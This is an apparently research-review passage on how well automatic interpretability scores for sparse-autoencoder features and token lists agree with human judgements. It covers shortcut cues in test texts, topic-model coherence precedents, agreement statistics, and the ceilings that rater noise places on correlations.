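The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the marks follow the same distribution in both kinds of text and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Suppose 80% of active texts have fewer than three marks, compared with 10% of inactive ones. If we know nothing else about the marks, TV is 0.7, and answering yes to texts with fewer than three marks scores 0.85. Choosing the marks for inactive texts from the same distribution as for active texts would bring every rule that uses only the marks down to 0.5. Chen derived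 this remedy but didn't test it.

The score for the rule based on the ninth token is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked. Chen reconstructed the marks from the software and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in inactive texts were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. The rule based on the number of marks doesn't have this problem.

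The answers were available without the explanation, but these results don't show that the language models used the shortcut. The position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer in only 16 texts per model, and the models seldom followed it. They accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active texts whose ninth token was unmarked, and rejected all 5 inactive texts whose ninth token was marked. It remains unclear whether they used the number of marks.

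Chen also tested whether the shortcut changes which features appear to have the best explanations. The scores came from a different test, in which a model predicts how active a feature is on each token and is scored by the correlation between its predictions and the true values. The model was Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Its average score for 49 features was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's texts and 0.331 on ordinary web text cut at random points. The shortcut may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets of texts also differed in length and in the share of active examples. Both sets of scores ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.732, and the preregistered test didn't show that the shortcut had distorted the ranking. But with one model and 49 features from one autoencoder, the test could have missed a moderate distortion.

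On the randomly cut texts, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when Chen gave Jev explanations of other features. So an automatic score can depend on the content of an explanation if the test questions don't give away the answers. Chen recommends reporting every automatic score alongside the best score a rule can reach without the explanation.

None of Chen's tests used token lists, and a list has no marks or central token to give it away, but the same check is easy to adapt. In a ten-way test, the judge could choose with no evidence, or with evidence from another vector. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did the latter for their generated texts. Accuracy on the text concepts dropped to zero, because in 97% of cases the judge chose the concept that the texts had come from. They did not run this control on the J-lens summaries. Running the test with no evidence would also be useful, since the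 untrained copy of Qwen reached nearly twice the chance level on the text concepts. The vector may already have influenced what that model wrote, but some of the right answers may have been easier to guess.

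## How far automatic scores agree with people

Even an automatic score that depends on the content of an explanation might be high for explanations that people find useless, or low for ones they understand well. Testing this requires comparing the score with people's judgements of the same material. Researchers who study topic models have made such comparisons the longest, using word lists that look much like token lists.

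### The precedent from topic models

In the word-intrusion study by Chang and colleagues, the topic models that best predicted unseen documents tended to have the least coherent lists. This is probably partly because the predictions depend on the probabilities of thousands of words, while participants saw only five words from each topic. A model can predict documents better by improving its estimates for uncommon words, without making the top five more coherent. The tuned lens may be similar. It predicts a language model's output well but often fails to show the intermediate concepts a reader would want to see.

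Researchers later relied on coherence scores such as NPMI, which at least depend on the words people see. In 2021, Hoyle and colleagues tested these scores in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*. They were concerned that the scores had been developed for older topic models and that nobody had checked them against human judgement for newer neural ones. They compared one older model with two neural ones on newspaper and Wikipedia articles, with 50 topics each time. People rated how related the top words were on a three-point scale and, in a separate task, looked for intruders. The automatic scores favoured one model in cases where the human judgements showed no clear winner.

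This can happen even if a score is fairly good at telling clear lists from unclear ones. Suppose NPMI correlates with human ratings at 0.60 within each of two models, and people find the models' lists equally clear on average. One model's lists contain rarer words, which raises their average NPMI by 0.05. If NPMI has a standard deviation of 0.10 within each model, and there are 50 lists per model, the standard error of the difference is 0.10 × √(2/50) = 0.02. The difference is 2.5 standard errors, large enough for a researcher to conclude, wrongly, that one model's lists are clearer. The correlation over all 100 lists falls only from 0.60 to 0.58, so a researcher who checked only that correlation would not notice the problem.

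A comparison of the logit lens and the J-lens could go wrong in the same way. If one lens tends to produce rarer words or more spelling variants, it may get a higher automatic score for that reason alone, even if the score correlates fairly well with human ratings.

Language models agree with people more closely than scores based on word counts do, at least on some tasks. *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models* (Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found that a language model's judgements correlated more strongly with people's than existing automatic scores did. But the model was better at rating lists than at finding intruders, so a model that can replace people in one task may not be able to replace them in another. *ProxAnn* (2025) used a more practical task, in which people read texts assigned to a topic, worked out a category and applied it to other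 documents. The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. Because this task used texts, it doesn't show how well the models would replace people who had only a list of words.

### Four recent checks

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way of training SAEs that discourages splitting one concept among several features. It scores a feature by having a language model read 15 texts that activate the feature and write a description. GPT-5-mini then uses the description to predict which of 15 new texts activate the feature, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

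Three annotators recruited at a university, with high-school-level English, read the same activating texts for 30 features, wrote their own descriptions and made 450 predictions each. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's. But the feature-by-feature correlations between the resulting scores were only 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86 for the three annotators, with an average of 0.74.

The annotators worked from their own descriptions, so the study shows that people and language models draw similar conclusions from the same texts. It doesn't show that a person could make the same predictions from the language model's description, let alone from a list of tokens.

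Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, came closer to testing whether people accept a language model's explanation. They built an agent that describes what activates an SAE feature, what it promotes, and how the two are connected. One feature responds to text about tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia", so the agent connected tourism with particular destinations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then rated from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supported the connection, and a rating of 4 or more counted as a pass.

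Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated 40 of these explanations without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings. One agreed with DeepSeek's pass or fail decisions on 38 of the 40 features, and the other on 37. With so few features, the exact 95% intervals for these agreement rates are wide, from 83% to 99% and from 80% to 98%. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with DeepSeek's.

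Another of the agent's scores is more relevant to token lists. For this score, the judge marks which of the tokens that a feature promotes and suppresses fit the description. The two researchers also rated how well the descriptions fitted the output, but Liu and colleagues compared an automatic score only with the ratings of the connection.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) explains a different part of some language models, the many small networks called experts. These models send each token to only a few experts. The team wrote descriptions of the text that goes to each expert, and a language model used them to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage had gone to that expert. In a human check of 150 examples with two raters each, people agreed with the language model about as well as they agreed with each other.

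The same paper tests bare lists of tokens, but without human readers. For each expert in one model, the team listed the 100 tokens that most often went to it, and counted a passage as a match if any highlighted token was on the list. These lists scored 0.30, against 0.49 for the full descriptions. When a language model first summarised the token statistics in words, the score was 0.35. But the lists came from counting the tokens each expert received, and a readout can give quite different tokens.

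The weakest correlation comes from Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*. Their method, Obj-Disco, searches for written objectives that describe what a model's training rewarded, such as "Increase response length and verbosity". It accepts an objective only if it is "human-interpretable", which the paper defines as

average of |r − s| ≤ ε

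Here r is the objective's score for one of the model's responses, s is the score a person would give after reading the objective, and ε is the largest acceptable average gap. In practice, language models supply both r and s, so an objective can count as human-interpretable without anyone reading it. In a check with 15 participants and 400 judgements, the correlation between people's judgements and the language models' was 0.497. Even if all 400 judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.42 to 0.57.

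In another of the paper's studies, participants saw responses from successive stages of training and chose the matching objective from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time when Obj-Disco had selected the responses and 25.5% when the responses were random, with chance at 25%. Accuracy also depends on the example responses and the wrong options, so participants' errors aren't direct evidence against the language models' judgements.

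None of these four checks measured whether people and a judge agree when they see only a token list. The closest evidence comes from the audit of the Sparse Readout Prism, where the only human rater knew what each feature was supposed to show, and from the LatentLens study, where the people and the judge could also see the image.

### Why the percentages and correlations are hard to compare

The figures for the four checks, from 97.3% down to 0.497, can't be used to rank them. Raw agreement and correlation measure different things, and both depend on the items in the test.

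Raw agreement is high whenever one answer is much more common than the other. If a judge and a reader each label a random 95% of lists coherent, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them on average. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero.

This doesn't seem to explain the high agreement in *C2R*. In the paper's example, 6 of the 15 test texts contain "round" or "circular", the words in the feature's description. If people and GPT-5-mini each answered yes for 40% of texts, chance agreement would be 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%, and 97.3% agreement would give a κ of (0.973 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.94. If only 3% of the texts had activated the feature, the same agreement would give a κ of about 0.54.

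The two researchers who rated the agent's explanations agreed on 92.5% of pass decisions, with a κ of 0.826. They also classified the relation between what activates each feature and what it promotes as equivalent, shifted or broken, and agreed on 70% of those labels, with a κ of 0.576. κ corrects for chance agreement, which was about 57% for the first task and 29% for the second, so the second result is less bad than the raw percentages suggest.

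F1, which Lasy and colleagues use to score their descriptions, also depends on how common each answer is. It combines precision, the share of yes answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that get a yes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that always answers yes has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of true cases, b, so its F1 is 2b / (1 + b). That is 0.67 when half the cases are true, but 0.26 when 15% are, as in *RouterInterp*. An F1 of 0.49 is therefore well above the 0.26 from always answering yes in *RouterInterp*, while 0.60 on a balanced test would be below the corresponding 0.67.

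Correlation has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how much the items vary. The annotators in *C2R* disagreed with GPT-5-mini on about 12 of their 450 predictions. Each disagreement changes a feature's score by 1/15, or 6.7 percentage points. If the 12 disagreements fell on different features, the variance of the difference between the two scores would be 12/30 × 0.067² ≈ 0.0018. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of s, then

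r = 1 − (variance of the difference) / 2s²

A correlation of 0.74 implies that s, the variation between features, is about 6 points. If the features had varied by 13 points, the same 12 disagreements would have given a correlation of about 0.95. Most of the features were easy, with average automatic scores of around 0.92, so there was little variation. The high agreement is therefore compatible with the moderate correlation.

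The choice of features may also have raised DeepSeek's agreement with the researchers. Its pass decisions matched the two researchers' on more than 92% of the 40 features, but matched GPT-5.6 Sol's on only 80.4% in the larger experiment. Liu and colleagues chose the 40 features to include low, middle and high scores, and obvious successes and failures are easy to agree on. In the larger experiment, the average rating was 4.0, exactly the threshold for passing. Another explanation, that DeepSeek judges more like an interpretability researcher than like another language model, seems unlikely.

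Some comparisons can't establish agreement. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people and GPT-4o the activating texts for 100 SAE features. Both sorted the features into low-level, high-level and undiscernible, and rated their interpretability from 1 to 5. The paper reports that people and GPT-4o put nearly identical shares of the features in each category, and that most of their ratings differed by less than 2 points.

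However, two judges can use the categories equally often and still disagree about which features belong in them. If both assigned 60%, 30% and 10% of features to the three categories at random, they would agree on only 46% of the features. Similar ratings don't establish agreement either. GPT-4o's average rating for features of this type was above 4.4, and two judges who chose between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin would never differ by more than a point, even though their ratings would be uncorrelated. The results may reflect real agreement, but showing it would require a κ or a correlation across the 100 features.

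A correlation also depends on whether it is calculated over features or over methods. Jin and colleagues scored five types of SAE with both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. The correlation between the two judges' scores was between 0.81 and 0.94 across the features of each type, and works out at 0.99 across the five average scores. Averaging over many features cancels random errors, so a judge can be too unreliable to assess one list and still rank methods well. But averaging doesn't cancel a bias in favour of one method, so the method with the highest automatic score can still differ from the one people rate highest.

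### The ceiling set by human disagreement

A low correlation can also come from the people. Suppose each rating is the sum of a list's true clarity, meaning the average rating that a very large number of people would give it, and a random error. The error makes the ratings vary more without bringing them any closer to the automatic score. If the error is unrelated to that score,

observed correlation = correlation with true clarity × √reliability

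Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between lists. It was 0.43 for one person's coherence rating in the Steerling-8B study. Even a perfect automatic score, with a correlation of 1 with true clarity, would therefore have an expected correlation of only √0.43 ≈ 0.66 with single ratings. Averaging several ratings per list raises the ceiling:

| Ratings averaged per list | Reliability | Highest expected correlation |
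|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of a score's correlation with true clarity. For Obj-Disco's 0.497, the estimate depends heavily on how reliable the human judgements were. It would be 0.76, which is fairly good, if their reliability were 0.43, but only 0.56 if it were 0.80. In the second case, most of the gap between 0.497 and a perfect correlation would come from the language models. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth when a study reports only the correlation between people and a judge.

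Comparing a judge with one person at a time can also make the judge look better than it is. With a reliability of 0.43, two people's ratings correlate at 0.43 on average. A judge that correlates at 0.43 with single ratings therefore agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, although its correlation with true clarity is only 0.66. *RouterInterp* found that agreement between the judge and people was comparable to agreement among people, which is reassuring only if the human raters agreed well.

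The two researchers in the study by Liu and colleagues agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.865. If this is treated as the reliability of one rating, an automatic score could correlate with that rating at no more than about 0.93, and DeepSeek's correlations, corrected for this limit, would be 0.87 and 0.84. But the researchers were specialists judging written explanations, and lay readers would probably agree less about raw tokens.

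The formula for the ceiling fails if the people and the judge make the same errors. In *C2R*, the annotators and GPT-5-mini made predictions about the same 15 texts for each feature. If a feature's texts were unusually difficult, both would give it a low score, which would raise the correlation even if the feature were clear. Giving people and the judge different texts for the same feature would remove this effect.

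### Features that look clear despite low scores

Automatic scores can also be too low. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably an SAE feature activates on texts similar to those that activate it. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating texts for each feature and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Their method doesn't use a written description of the feature, so a bad description can't lower the result.

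Across 2,061 features from Gemma-2-2B, sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with a standard automatic interpretability score. That score uses a written description and a judge's predictions, much like the one in *C2R*. The team inspected features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores. Most looked interpretable, and the team attributed their low scores mainly to noise in the automatic evaluation.

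This explanation is plausible, because a low score can have causes other than an unclear feature. The language model may write a poor description, the judge may misapply a good one, or the test may include a few unusual texts. But the evidence is informal. The researchers already knew the features had high sensitivity when they looked at them, and people can find a pattern in almost any set of examples.

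The paper's blinded human study doesn't settle the question, because it included only features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Annotators compared a new text with several activating ones, without knowing where the new text came from. They rated 79% of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the activating texts. For 24 texts that really did activate it, the figure was 83%. (With samples this small, the difference could be about 20 points in either direction.)

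These results also show that people and a judge can agree and both be wrong about a feature. Of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the similar texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Suppose a feature responds to some mentions of watermelons but not others. A judge given the description "watermelons" will do well if the inactive texts are random, since few of them will mention watermelons. A person would probably accept the description too. The mistake would show up only if the inactive texts included some about watermelons.

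A list such as "walked, sold, thought, built, sang" would be the token-list equivalent of the low-scoring but clear features. It gets a low NPMI, although most readers can see that the words are all past-tense verbs. To find out how common such lists are, researchers could take lists with low, middle and high automatic scores, mix in lists for random directions, and have people name them all without seeing the scores. If people often agreed on a correct name for each low-scoring list, but rarely agreed on names for the lists from random directions, the automatic score would be missing real patterns.

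### Finding the cause of a gap

When automatic scores differ from people's ratings of token lists, there are three likely causes. The automatic judge may use knowledge that readers lack, it may respond to cues unrelated to the list, or the human ratings may be too noisy. Each cause needs a different fix, and a single correlation between the scores and the ratings can't show which one is responsible.

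When the judge is given the concept's name, as in known concept alignment, this extra information is a likely cause of any difference between its ratings and readers'. To test this, researchers can hide the name and any other information the readers don't have. If the judge's ratings then move closer to the readers', the extra information was at least part of the cause. Researchers can also show the name to a second group of readers and check whether their ratings move closer to the judge's.

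To test for misleading cues, researchers should replace the list with one for another direction and keep everything else the same. A judge that uses its knowledge of the concept to interpret the list should give the wrong list a much lower rating. A judge that responds to the name itself, or to the wording of the options, will hardly change its rating. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen ran this kind of test with swapped explanations.

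Noise in the human ratings lowers their correlation with the automatic scores but shouldn't make people's average rating higher or lower. Researchers can test for noise by collecting more ratings of the same lists, which should raise the correlation by the amount the reliability formula predicts. More ratings won't fix a disagreement that arises because the automatic judge measures something different from what people are rating.

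Suppose three people rate each of 100 token lists, and an automatic judge that sees the concepts' names has a correlation of 0.45 with their average ratings. If one person's rating has a reliability of 0.43, noise in the averages limits the correlation to about 0.83, and correcting for that noise raises the judge's correlation to 0.54. Using eight raters instead of three should raise the observed correlation only to about 0.50. If hiding the names raises the observed correlation to 0.70 with the original three raters, the corrected correlation becomes 0.84, and most of the disagreement came from the judge seeing the names. If hiding the names changes the correlation little, and the judge still gives high ratings to lists from other directions, it is probably responding to cues.
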